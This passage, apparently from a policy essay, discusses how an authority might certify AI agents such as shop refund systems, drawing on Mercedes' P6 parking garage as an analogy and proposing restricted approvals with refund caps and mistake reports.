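The authority would test the class thoroughly in a sample of shops. Each additional shop would then run an automatic check before the agent could start, as P6 does before a car moves. If shops share a payment service, the authority would need to examine it only once.

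Two shops in the same class could still have very different refund policies and customers, so each shop would have to test for itself whether the agent treats its customers correctly.

Companies also need to agree on the technical details. Reid and colleagues warn that the large suppliers of agents may adopt incompatible standards, and note that no institution is clearly responsible for making the suppliers' identity systems work together. NIST might be a natural candidate, but it can't require companies to adopt its standards.

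### Agents that go everywhere

Approving a class of refund systems does not help with an agent that plans holidays, edits spreadsheets and answers email, because nobody can approve every environment such an agent might enter. IMDA points out that an agent whose main tool is a computer and browser can do almost anything a person could do with them.

An authority would need to approve only some of what an agent does. A Mercedes can drive itself inside the P6 garage but needs a driver on the road outside. Similarly, a general-purpose agent could read any website but complete purchases only through approved checkouts, and a person would complete any other purchase.

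The comparison is imperfect because an agent carries information from one place to the next. A false review on an unapproved website could lead the agent to buy the wrong product, and the approved checkout would still process the order correctly. The checkout would therefore have to show the user the product, seller and price before payment, and the user would have to read them.

It makes sense to start with narrow uses in which mistakes are serious or hard to reverse, such as payments and changes to medical records. Approval is worth more there, and there are fewer actions to examine. For an agent that only summarises an inbox, approval would probably take more work than it is worth.

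Even for a narrow use, the authority could start with a restricted approval. It might let the shop's agent make refunds of up to $25, at most one a minute, and require a report on every mistake. After several months, the shop could apply for a higher cap, using its own records as evidence.
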